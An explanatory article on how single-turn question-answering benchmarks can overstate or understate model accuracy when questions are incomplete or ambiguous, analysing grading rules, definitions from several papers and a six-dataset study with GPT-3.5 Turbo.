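# Why single-turn question-answering benchmarks can overstate model accuracy when questions are incomplete or ambiguous

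## What a single-turn benchmark measures

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the replies. Many question-answering benchmarks are single-turn, meaning the model receives one question and gives one reply. A grader compares that reply with the answer the benchmark counts as correct, called the reference answer or, in many papers, the gold answer. The model's accuracy is the share of replies that pass. This works well for "What is the capital of France?" because everyone who asks wants the same answer. Other questions depend on something the user has not written down, and for those, accuracy can be higher or lower than the rate at which users get the answer they wanted.

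The answer to "Can I get Housing Benefit?" depends on facts the question leaves out. Housing Benefit is a British payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. According to the government's guidance page, *Housing Benefit*, only people who have reached State Pension age or who live in supported, sheltered or temporary housing can make a new claim, and savings above £16,000 or full-time study will usually rule a person out. Among people asking this same question, a single renter of 70 with small savings can probably claim, a 40-year-old renting an ordinary private flat cannot, and a 40-year-old in a refuge for survivors of domestic abuse can.

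Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, this question and one rule: people who are single and under 35 can get the benefit only for a bedsit or one room in shared accommodation. The model answered yes, for a single person under 35 in that kind of housing. When the researchers, playing the user, replied that they were not single and under 35, the model changed its answer to "No".

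A single-turn test would have ended after the first of these two turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). The model would be marked correct if the reference answer were "Yes" and incorrect if it were "No", but neither result would show whether this user can claim. The user had to notice that the first answer was about somebody else and write again. A hastier user might have stopped at "Yes". The second answer, "No", is not clearly better. It does not follow from the rule, which applies only to single people under 35 and restricts what they can claim for, although Naik and colleagues present it as the corrected reply.

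A more useful first reply would have been a clarifying question asking for the missing information. The Housing Benefit question comes from ShARC, a dataset that Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*. They collected 948 passages of official rules and had annotators write questions that nobody could answer directly from them. In ShARC, the correct response to such a question is often a follow-up question.

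### Incomplete and ambiguous questions

An incomplete question lacks a fact needed to answer it. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives the example "What's the capital?", which cannot be answered until the user names a country or region. An ambiguous question has two or more readings that lead to different correct answers. The paper's example is "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", which could refer to the football team or the baseball team. Both kinds of question are underspecified, meaning that they do not fix one answer with the context given.

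Whether a question is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording. "What's the capital?" is clear if the user mentioned Peru two messages earlier.

An ambiguous question has a default reading, which most people or models assume when they see only the question, and an intended reading, which is the one the user has in mind. The two often coincide, so people can usually get by with loosely worded questions. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where they may differ, a Google search asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November. Most people asking probably want the cinema date, but someone writing about the premiere wants the earlier date and may not know that there are two.

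Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) compares several classifications and finds the same question, about Gwen Stacy's real name in a Spider-Man film, under "missing information" in one paper and "literal versus implied meaning" in another. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also counts subjective and open-ended requests as underspecified, which makes its category much wider. Naik and colleagues label the Housing Benefit question ambiguous because they classify a question by the message exchange that follows it. By the definition above, the question is incomplete because the user has left out age, housing and savings.

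### How a benchmark grades a reply

In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set a pattern that many later benchmarks followed. They paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from Wikipedia, write questions about them and highlight the words that answered each question. This produced 107,785 items, each with a question, a context passage and a reference answer. They collected at least two more answers from other workers for each question used in testing. Benchmarks of general knowledge also pair questions with reference answers, but don't include a passage.

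They graded replies in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives a reply 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

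When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

The Harry Potter question shows how these rules behave. Suppose the reference answer is "16 November 2001".

| Reply | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2001 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| 4 November 2001 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The film opened in cinemas on 16 November 2001 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/3 | 0.55 |
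| 4 November 2001 at the London premiere, 16 November 2001 in cinemas | 0 | 3/11 | 3/3 | 0.43 |
| Do you mean the premiere or the general release? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The premiere date is wrong according to the reference answer, yet it scores higher than a full sentence containing the right date. The reply that covers both readings scores lower than that sentence, and the clarifying question scores zero. Some of this happens because counting words is a crude way to score answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others', they got 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most of the shortfall came from inessential words that one person included and another left out.

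Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge instead, giving it the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asking whether the reply is correct. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scoring with human marking on 1,288 replies from eight models. The correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model. However, the researchers first discarded questions whose reference answer was wrong, so the 0.85 measures how well a judge applies a sound reference answer. It does not show what the judge should do when a question supports a second answer.

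SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, adds a third grade, "not attempted", to correct and incorrect. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues have a judge grade each reply. The judge's instructions include a sample question about the names of Barack Obama's children and a sample reply that asks which Obama the user means. The reply is to be graded "not attempted", the same as "I don't know". That grade is fair here, since the user has already named the man, but the scheme has no separate grade for a clarifying question that the user would have welcomed.

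The arithmetic discourages asking, too. With *c* correct replies, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, SimpleQA's combined score is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

Wei and colleagues point out that a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than half sure, but the formula also rewards much weaker guesses. A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds c / (2c + 2i + n + 1), which is roughly half the current score. For example, a model with 40 correct replies (c), 40 incorrect (i) and 20 not attempted (n) scores 0.44. On the next question, a guess with more than a 22% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a clarifying question. If a question has two equally likely readings and the model knows the answer to each, picking one at random always raises the expected score. Wei and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty for wrong answers. A large penalty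 would remove the incentive to guess, but a clarifying question would still earn the same zero as a refusal.

The three-grade scheme remains in use. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses a judge with the same grades, as does *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the original questions. Haas and colleagues had the original judge grade each reply ten times to find those it graded inconsistently. In one such reply, about a Colombian footballer named Juan Guzmán, the model responded that it could not find him and that details such as his teams might help narrow the search. The judge graded this as an attempt in some runs but not in others.

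### Three quantities in one score

A single accuracy figure can combine three kinds of accuracy that are worth measuring separately, because a model can be strong on one and weak on another. The first is accuracy on complete questions, which depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning. The second is accuracy on the first reply to an underspecified question, which also depends on whether the model correctly guesses what the user meant. The third is accuracy after the model receives the missing information.

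An invented example shows how far a benchmark score can differ from accuracy in real use. Suppose a model answers 90% of complete questions correctly. On underspecified questions, its first reply gives 40% of users the answer they wanted, and this rises to 85% after they supply the missing information. If one in five benchmark questions is underspecified, and the reference answers match what users wanted, the model scores 80%. If half of the questions in real use are underspecified, the first reply is right 65% of the time, so the benchmark overstates first-reply accuracy by 15 points. After users supply the missing information, the model is right 87.5% of the time, so the benchmark understates its final accuracy by 7.5 points.

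Accuracy on the first reply is the hardest of these to measure, because the grader has to know what the user wanted. Malaviya and colleagues give the example "Is coffee good for you?". A reply about antioxidants and alertness may satisfy a healthy reader but be unacceptable for someone with a medical condition that coffee worsens. A grader who sees only the question and the reply can't tell which verdict is right.

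Accuracy measured with the necessary information supplied also needs careful interpretation, because in practice the user has to volunteer that information or the model has to ask for it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) treats obtaining the missing facts as a separate ability. It tests whether a model has gathered enough to determine the answer, apart from whether it then answers correctly. A model could do very well when given all the facts and still fail its users because it never asks for the missing ones.

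### Where the error enters

The choice of questions, the choice of reference answer, and the way the model receives the missing information can each make a benchmark score too high or too low.

Benchmark builders usually try to keep underspecified questions out. SimpleQA's question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right; they had to ask which city or which company. Haas and colleagues removed further questions that they found clearly ambiguous. The 2,500 expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) must each have an unambiguous solution that is easy to check. These rules are sensible for measuring knowledge, but the resulting scores describe accuracy on complete questions and will overestimate accuracy for people who ask things like "Can I get Housing Benefit?". If underspecified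 questions are included unnoticed, scores can instead be too low, because the model loses marks on questions that nobody could have answered with confidence.

When a question has more than one defensible answer, the score depends on which one the benchmark uses as its reference. If the reference follows the default reading, a model that always assumes that reading is marked correct, and the score overstates its accuracy for users who meant something else. If the reference follows a less common reading, or includes only one of several correct answers, a model can be marked wrong for an answer that would have satisfied the person asking.

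A single-turn benchmark gives the model no information after the first message, so a model that would have been right after one clarifying question gets no credit for it. Multi-turn tests remove that limit but introduce other distortions. The tester may provide every fact in one message or spread them over several, and a model that commits to a guess early may do worse when the facts are spread out. Whoever plays the user can also reveal too much. Correcting the model's first reply shows that it was wrong, which leaves only one other answer to a yes-or-no question. In the Housing Benefit exchange, the user's correction began with "No", and the model's revised reply was only "No".

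## Defining incomplete and ambiguous questions by the messages exchanged

Naik and colleagues called the Housing Benefit question ambiguous because of what happened after the model answered it. To find out when a language model needs feedback from its user, they looked for signs in the sequence of messages. Anyone with a transcript can apply this kind of definition without deciding what the user had in mind. But the same question can get different labels depending on how a model replies.

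### Messages, turns and context

The model defines a message as a triple (*a*, *m*, *b*), where *a* is the sender, *m* is the text and *b* is the receiver. The text belongs to one of four types. A question, written ?, contains exactly one question. An answer, written !, can contain several answers or none. A statement, written ⊤, contains one or more statements. A termination, written □, ends the exchange. Questions are numbered, and each answer has the number of the question it responds to, so !₂ answers ?₂ even if ?₁ is still open.

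Each turn has two messages, the user's and then the model's. When the model replies on turn *i*, its context is its background knowledge plus every message sent so far, from message 1 to the user's latest, message 2*i* − 1.

Their worked example is about the heights of two children. On the first turn, the user states that child x is 4 feet tall. On the second, the user states that child y's height is the square root of child x's height. The model acknowledges each statement. On the third turn, the user asks how tall y is, and the model replies "+2 or −2". Its context for that reply is the five messages sent so far plus its prior knowledge, which should include the fact that heights are positive. On the fourth turn, the user points out that heights are positive, and the model replies "+2".

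### The oracle

Naik and colleagues first define incomplete and ambiguous questions using an oracle, an imaginary party that is always right and knows everything up to the present, including what other people have said in their conversations. The oracle takes one question and either answers it or ends the exchange. If the model passes on the user's question and the oracle gives no answer, the question is incomplete, since the model can't answer it either. If the oracle gives more than one answer, the question is ambiguous. The height question is neither, because the oracle gives only one answer, +2. The model's own two answers don't make it ambiguous, because the definition counts only the oracle's.

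Naik and colleagues do not specify how much the oracle knows about the user. In an example from ShARC, the dataset of official rules, the user asks "Does this country have social security agreements with the UK?" The accompanying passage lists Kosovo, Mauritius, Montenegro and New Zealand. The model asks which country the user means, the user says Montenegro, and the model answers yes. An oracle that knew everything would know the user meant Montenegro and answer at once. It would also know the age, savings and housing of anybody asking about Housing Benefit, so it would never find that question incomplete. The definition makes sense only if the oracle knows no more about the user than the user has said.

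Even with the limit in place, the definitions also don't determine how the oracle should respond to a question like "What's the capital?" It could decline to answer, which would make the question incomplete, or list the capital of every country, which would make it ambiguous. The paper's introduction doesn't resolve this, because it links incompleteness to unclear terms and ambiguity to unstated conditions, nearly the reverse of the usual meanings.

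Nobody has an oracle. A follow-up paper, *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions* (Naik, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), adds that even an available oracle might cost too much to consult. An oracle would also be poorly suited to conversation, since it neither explains its answers nor tries to repair a faulty question.

### Two patterns that stand in for the oracle

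Naik and colleagues avoid needing the oracle by defining two patterns that are visible in a transcript. A question is "possibly incomplete" if the model replies with a question and the user answers it (?₁, ?₂, !₂). A question is "possibly ambiguous" if the model answers and the user then makes a statement (?₁, !₁, ⊤). In both patterns, the model's next reply can be anything.

The table applies the oracle and the patterns to the three examples. Naik and colleagues give the oracle's response only for the height question. The other entries follow from their definitions, assuming an oracle without the facts declines to answer.

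| Question | Oracle that knows only what the user has said | Oracle that also knows the user's situation | Label from the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| How tall is child y? | One answer: neither | One answer: neither | Possibly ambiguous |
| Does this country have an agreement with the UK? | No answer: incomplete | One answer: neither | Possibly incomplete |
| Can I get Housing Benefit? | No answer: incomplete | One answer: neither | Possibly ambiguous |

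The label based on the exchange matches the less informed oracle's label only for the question about social security agreements, and it never matches the better informed oracle's label. The height question is wrongly flagged, because the user had left nothing out and the model failed to use common knowledge. The Housing Benefit question is labelled ambiguous only because the model answered before it had the missing facts.

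Naik and colleagues are fairly cautious about the patterns. They include "possibly" in both labels and describe the definitions as axioms whose consequences they want to study. Problems arise when readers treat the labels as facts about the questions.

### How the model's reply decides the label

In each example in the next table, a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and wants the date of the London premiere, 4 November 2001. Only the model's reply and the user's reaction change.

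| Model's first reply | What the user does next | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the user wants the premiere or the general release | Chooses the premiere | Possibly incomplete |
| Gives 16 November 2001, the cinema date | Explains that they meant the premiere | Possibly ambiguous |
| Gives 16 November 2001 | Accepts the date and leaves | None |
| Gives 4 November 2001 | Leaves satisfied | None |
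| Gives both dates and explains the difference | Leaves satisfied | None |

The same dataset will seem to have many incomplete questions if the model tends to ask for clarification, or many ambiguous ones if it tends to guess. This probably explains why Naik and colleagues labelled more than twice as many ShARC questions ambiguous as incomplete, even though the dataset's questions need a follow-up by design. Most likely, the model often answered when it should have asked.

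In ShARC, whether a question needs a follow-up depends instead on the rule and on what the user has already said, regardless of how the model under test behaves. An annotator read the rule and the question and asked for a missing fact. A program playing the user replied "yes" or "no" at random, and the annotator then either gave the final answer or asked for the next fact. Other annotators filled in the branches that the random replies had missed. However, when three annotators independently chose between "yes", "no" and a follow-up question, Saeidi and colleagues measured 72.3% agreement.

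The pattern for ambiguity also matches exchanges in which the model simply answered wrongly. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the user objects, the exchange counts as possibly ambiguous, although the question has one reading and one answer. Naik and colleagues give a similar example. A model was asked about the first representative government in the Western world and named Ancient Greece, but the reference answer was the Roman Republic. The user replied that it began in 509 BC and asked again which government it was, and the model then gave the reference answer. The user had supplied a clue based on knowing the right answer, rather than choosing between two readings of the question.

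Read literally, the pattern also covers questions that are clear and complete. A question counts as possibly ambiguous if the user makes any statement after the answer, even "Thanks, that's helpful." A clear request counts as possibly incomplete if the model asks a needless question about it and the user answers.

In the experiments, the user wrote back to correct or clarify, so stray thanks were not a problem. But this procedure nearly guarantees Naik and colleagues' finding that every question needing more than one turn was either incomplete or ambiguous. In all six of their datasets, the shares of incomplete questions, ambiguous questions and questions answered correctly on the first turn add up to 100%. A model's first reply is almost always a question or an answer. If it is a question, the user answers it and the exchange fits the pattern for incompleteness. If it is a wrong answer,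 the user adds a clarification and the exchange fits the pattern for ambiguity. Almost any failed first turn therefore gets one of the two labels, whatever caused the failure.

### Exchanges that leave no trace

The patterns also miss underspecified questions when the model makes a lucky guess, because the exchange ends after one turn. If the person asking about Housing Benefit had been 30, single and living in a bedsit, they might have accepted the model's "Yes" and left, and the question would have received no label, just like a complete question. This is the more serious fault for judging single-turn benchmarks, because lucky guesses inflate the score.

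A model can often guess the right answer to an incomplete question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tests an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on MediQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice clinical questions. When the model had only limited information about each patient and was told to pick an option without asking anything, it was right 69%, 60% and 58% of the time on three sets of questions, compared with 91%, 88% and 86% when it had the full information. Some of the correct answers must be chance, and in other cases the first symptoms may already have made one option much more likely than the rest. A reader who saw only the question and the correct answer could not tell from them that the model had lacked information.

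An ambiguous question can go undetected when the model covers every reading, just as it can when the model guesses correctly. A model that gives both Harry Potter dates has handled the ambiguity properly, so the user has no reason to write back. A low count of "possibly ambiguous" questions could therefore mean that the questions were clear, that the model guessed well, that it covered every reading, or that users failed to notice wrong answers.

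Both patterns need at least two turns, so using them to label the questions in a single-turn benchmark requires continuing the conversations first. The follow-up by Naik and colleagues points out that a model cannot use the patterns to decide whether to ask for clarification, because they depend on a reply it has not yet given. The paper uses the patterns only to describe datasets. A separate classifier inspects each question before the model answers, and its labels turned out quite different from those based on the patterns.

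The two labels also exclude each other. "Are the Giants playing near me tonight?" could be about football or baseball, and it also lacks the user's location, but it can get only one label because the scheme treats the model's first reply as either a question or an answer. The oracle is similarly limited, since it cannot both decline to answer and give several answers. Naik and colleagues accept that a question can probably be both incomplete and ambiguous, and that their definitions would need extending. Mixed replies such as "16 November 2001, or did you want the premiere?" would need attention too, because they combine an answer and a clarifying question, and the scheme gives each message a single type.

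### Defining an incomplete question by its missing facts

Other researchers define the two kinds of question without looking at any reply. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) divide answering into two steps. The model first translates the wording into a problem with a target value, other variables and constraints that connect them, and then solves for the target. If the wording could translate into several problems, Li and colleagues call this semantic ambiguity. If a problem lacks a value needed to work out the target, they call it underspecified, which corresponds to "incomplete" here.

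In one of their examples, Janet has some eggs and eats one, and the question is how many she has now. The translation is

*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1,

where *y* is the target, *x*₀ is the number she started with and *x*₁ is the number she ate. Nothing gives the value of *x*₀, so nobody can work out *y*. A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values, together with what the problem already states, determines the target. Here the smallest sufficient set is {*x*₀}, and the right clarifying question is how many eggs Janet had at the start. Li and colleagues restrict their benchmark to problems like this one, where a single missing value is enough.

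*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends the definition to questions with several missing values. The target is known if every way of filling in the variables that fits the constraints and known facts gives it the same value. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values makes the target known, whatever those values turn out to be. A sufficient set is minimal if no set with fewer variables is sufficient, and its size, *k*, measures how much is missing. The question about Janet's eggs has *k* = 1.

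Because the set has to work for every possible outcome, *k* describes the worst case, and a particular user may need to supply less. The paper illustrates this with a guessing game in which the player knows that an animal can swim and has four candidates left, shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. The player can tell them apart by learning whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so *k* = 3. If the animal is a shark, learning that it has gills is enough. The paper also says that identifying the penguin takes all three facts, but this is a mistake, because the penguin is the only candidate with feathers. Identifying the turtle does take all three, because some sharks also lay eggs.

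Housing Benefit is similar. Under the simplified rules given earlier, eligibility depends at least on age, type of housing, savings and full-time study. Someone with £20,000 in savings usually needs to mention only that. A 40-year-old in an ordinary private flat has to mention both age and housing. Someone who qualifies has to mention all of these facts.

Under this definition, Janet's question is incomplete even if a model answers "eleven" and happens to be right. The researchers also use the definition to penalize guessing. They pair the same incomplete problem with each answer that the known facts allow, so a model that always gives the most likely answer will fail on the other versions.

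To apply this definition, someone has to write down the variables and constraints. This is easy for sums about eggs and feasible for benefit rules, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for "Is coffee good for you?". The definition also assumes that the missing facts can be found. Every problem in the test has a sufficient set by design, but the paper acknowledges that in practice some gaps can't be filled with any available evidence. Finally, the definition can't detect a second reading of a question, because it starts from wording that someone has already translated into one problem.

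### Defining an ambiguous question by a list of readings

For each question *q*, Min and colleagues' annotators listed pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). Each *y* is a plausible answer to *q*, and each *x* is *q* with a small edit that makes *y* the only correct answer. The question is ambiguous if the list has more than one pair. The Harry Potter question has two pairs, one with "at the Odeon Leicester Square" added to the question and the other with "in cinemas" added.

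The list depends on the evidence as well as the wording. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, while a missing fact leaves no such sign. That seems right for "the Giants" but not for the Harry Potter question, which looks clear to anyone who doesn't know about the premiere. Min and colleagues found many such questions, whose second reading appeared only after some searching in Wikipedia.

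It is therefore hard to know when a list of answers is complete. Min and colleagues had two people work separately on each development and test question. On the development questions, their answers matched with an F1 of only 60.8, calculated over whole answers rather than words. A third person then reviewed the lists and made changes for 24% of the questions. On a sample of 50 questions, the researchers' own answers matched those of the checkers with an F1 of 89.0. People seem to agree much more on whether a proposed answer is acceptable than on what the full set is when they start from nothing.

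Lists also become awkward when the missing fact has many possible values. The answer to "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" depends on when the user is asking. To keep the lists manageable, annotators gave at most three recent events from before 2018. Still, *ASQA* (2022), a dataset of paragraph-length answers built on the same questions, reports between 2 and 46 readings for each ambiguous question. It excludes 417 questions with more than six readings because one coherent answer seemed unlikely to cover them all.

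*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) sets out conditions that each rewritten question should meet. A valid rewrite must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Two rewrites with the same answer count as one reading. If every correct answer has at least one valid rewrite, then the number of readings equals the number of different correct answers.

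Because the conditions concern only answers, "Who was Disney's first voice of Winnie-the-Pooh?" meets all of them as a rewrite of the snake question, since the answer to both is Sterling Holloway. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but say it does not arise in practice because they generate each rewrite from the original question. The conditions also do not distinguish incomplete questions from ambiguous ones. The Housing Benefit question has two possible answers, yes and no, and the user's missing circumstances are treated as wording that selects one of them.

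Tang and colleagues checked the lists that Min and colleagues had collected and found several kinds of fault. Some lists lacked plausible readings or contained wrong answers. One had six rewrites for "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" but only two different answers, the writer and the singer. Other questions were not ambiguous. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" combines two questions, each with one answer. The list for "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" gave a different answer for each of several dates. Tang and colleagues also reject this question, on the grounds that "latest" has only one answer. That is reasonable if the context includes the date of asking, but the question is incomplete for a model without access to the date.

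Tang and colleagues also separate the readings a question has from the readings a particular model can answer. They count a reading as available to a model if the model answers the rewritten question correctly in at least nine of ten attempts. The patterns in an exchange, by contrast, depend on both the question and the model and don't separate the two. They propose that a model should decline to answer if no reading is available to it, answer if one is, and ask if there are two or more. By this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking, even though a user who meant the 1967 film will get the wrong name.

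## Correctness by turn on six datasets

In March 2025, Naik and colleagues applied their two patterns to questions from six datasets. They counted how often a model's first reply was correct, then counted again with information from a second and a third turn. The first reply was correct for 92% of questions in one dataset and none in another, and the datasets with the lowest scores had the most incomplete and ambiguous questions. Much of that link follows from how the patterns work, but the experiment is still useful for judging where a benchmark score applies.

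### What the datasets contain

The six datasets differ in how much an answer depends on the person asking.

Of the six datasets, SQuAD omits the least information, because the model receives the passage that contains the answer. It is slightly unclear which version the researchers used. They cite the 2018 paper that added unanswerable questions to SQuAD, but their figure of just over 100,000 questions fits the 2016 original.

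NQ-open consists of real search queries, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. The model answers without seeing any passage. People often leave out a date or version when they search, but the answers are public facts and rarely depend on who is asking.

AmbigNQ, the dataset for which Min and colleagues listed possible readings, covers 14,042 of the NQ-open questions. Their annotators recorded ambiguity that the original questions already had, so it is misleading for Naik and colleagues to describe the dataset as a modification of NQ-open that introduces ambiguity.

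ShARC has about 32,000 conversations about official rules. The model receives the rule with the question, but the answer usually depends on the asker's circumstances, as it does for questions about Housing Benefit.

MultiWOZ has 8,438 conversations in which a customer wants something such as a hotel, restaurant or taxi. The model gets some context here too, but nobody can book a taxi until the customer gives a destination and a time, and people tend to mention these details one by one.

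MedDialog has 260,000 conversations between patients and doctors, but the model gets only the patient's question. A first message rarely contains everything a doctor needs. In an example from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a 35-year-old has pain in an upper limb. Trigger finger becomes a reasonable diagnosis only after three more answers: the pain is worst in the hand, the fingers don't change color in the cold, and a finger clicks or catches when it bends.

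MultiWOZ and MedDialog originally had a person giving the answers. In the experiment, the model took over that role.

### How the exchanges worked

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already about two years old at the time. They set its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.7, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. They put each question and any accompanying passage into a prompt with instructions, but they do not print the instructions. The wording matters because a prompt that invites the model to ask for missing details would produce more clarifying questions, and more of the dataset questions would then be labeled "incomplete".

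The researchers played the user themselves and replied with clarifications meant to improve the final answer. *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (Naik, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reuses the results as a baseline for a system that rewrites questions, and describes the marking in more detail. For 600 questions in total, a person compared the model's answers with the datasets' answers, checking up to 1,800 replies over three turns. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that other people should repeat the marking to reduce bias.

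The paper doesn't report how the 600 questions were split among the six datasets. An equal split of 100 per dataset would fit the published shares, which add up to exactly 1.00 in all 18 rows, with no rounding error. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.85 to 0.96 for a score of 0.92 and roughly 0.06 to 0.19 for a score of 0.11. The largest differences between datasets are therefore far too big to be due to chance, but differences of a few points could be.

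### Results on the first turn

The table gives the share of questions with each label and the share that the model answered correctly on the first turn.

| Dataset | Possibly incomplete | Possibly ambiguous | Correct on first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| NQ-open | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| AmbigNQ | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| ShARC | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
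| MedDialog | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Naik and colleagues sort the six datasets into three groups. SQuAD and NQ-open mostly need one turn. MedDialog needs several because its questions are mainly incomplete, and the other three need several because their questions are mainly ambiguous. AmbigNQ fits awkwardly in the last group, since the model answered 63% of its questions correctly on the first turn. The follow-up places it with NQ-open instead.

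The labels depend on what the model did, so the table is easier to read as a record of how often the model asked the user a question and how often it gave an answer that needed correcting.

The zero for MedDialog looks much less alarming when read this way, because the model asked a question in 92% of cases and gave an unsatisfactory answer in 8%, the same rate as on SQuAD. A single-turn benchmark that reported only accuracy would put the MedDialog and SQuAD results at opposite ends of the scale. If most of its questions to patients were sensible, the model behaved roughly as a doctor would, and the zero badly understates how well it did.

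The results on ShARC and MultiWOZ are more worrying. On ShARC, where the right response is often a follow-up question, the model asked one in only 28% of cases and answered in the rest. Most of those answers needed correcting. On MultiWOZ, it answered in 79% of cases but was right in only 4% of all cases.

Some of the ShARC answers may have been better than their marks. In the Housing Benefit exchange, the model said "Yes" and then summarized the rule fairly, so a careful user could see whether the condition applied to them. Naik and colleagues count this reply as an incorrect first response. They don't report how many other replies also stated a condition, so the score of 0.11 could be too low.

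The gap between NQ-open and AmbigNQ is also hard to interpret. AmbigNQ's questions come from NQ-open, yet the model scored 18 points lower on AmbigNQ. With 100 questions from each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The researchers may have picked AmbigNQ questions that had several readings, or they may have marked the two datasets differently. AmbigNQ often lists several acceptable answers, and the papers don't specify whether a reply had to match one of them, all of them or a particular one. If it had to match a particular one, some replies that followed a reasonable reading would have been marked wrong.

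As another explanation for the AmbigNQ result, Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's background knowledge resolved the ambiguity in most questions, since only 36% got the label. But a model that answers the default reading of a question can match the reference answer without resolving the ambiguity. The user in the experiment wanted whatever the reference answer was, so a chance match ended the exchange. Real users who meant something else would have been less satisfied with that answer.

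### Why the shares add up to one

Let *I* be the share of questions labelled incomplete, *A* the share labelled ambiguous and *C* the share answered correctly on the first turn. In every row,

*I* + *A* + *C* = 1, so *C* = 1 − (*I* + *A*).

The procedure makes this nearly inevitable because it assigns one of the two labels to almost any failed first turn. Having either label therefore indicates little more than failure on the first turn.

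If a weaker model answered only 60% of the SQuAD questions correctly, the researchers would correct the other 40%, and the share of questions labeled "incomplete or ambiguous" would rise from 8% to 40%, even though the questions and passages had not changed.

The same problem affects any correlation based on these figures. Across the six datasets, the correlation between first-turn correctness and the combined share of incomplete and ambiguous questions is exactly −1, as it would be for any scores that obeyed the equation. *Characterization and Detection of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, an abstract for a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, reports that correctness "correlates strongly" with the presence of incompleteness or ambiguity. But it defines both properties by the sequence of messages, so one would expect a strong correlation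 whatever the questions were like.

The published figures could not have counted against the researchers' hypothesis. A real test needs labels that don't depend on the model's reply. For AmbigNQ, the researchers could have used the dataset's own lists of readings to compare accuracy on questions with one reading and questions with several. Equal accuracy on both would have counted against the hypothesis.

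The separate shares do show whether the model tended to ask or to answer when it failed, so readers can tell that its zero on MedDialog and its 4% on MultiWOZ came from very different behavior.

### Results with more context

To test the effect of extra information, Naik and colleagues added details from the later turns to the initial context and labelled the questions again. In the next table, "one turn" means the original question with no additions. The last column shows the share of first-turn failures that became correct with context from three turns, assuming that no correct answer became wrong.

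| Dataset | Correct with one, two and three turns | Incomplete | Ambiguous | First-turn failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 | 63% |
| NQ-open | 0.81, 0.87, 0.89 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.13, 0.11 | 42% |
| AmbigNQ | 0.63, 0.69, 0.78 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.31, 0.22 | 41% |
| ShARC | 0.11, 0.60, 0.83 | 0.28, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.61, 0.38, 0.16 | 81% |
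| MultiWOZ | 0.04, 0.25, 0.48 | 0.21, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.75, 0.56, 0.34 | 46% |
| MedDialog | 0.00, 0.18, 0.26 | 0.92, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.08, 0.61, 0.56 | 26% |

Correctness improved the most on ShARC, probably because a rule often depends on one or two conditions, so one or two facts about the user can settle the answer. A single-turn score of 0.11 on questions like these would greatly understate what the model could do once it knew the facts.

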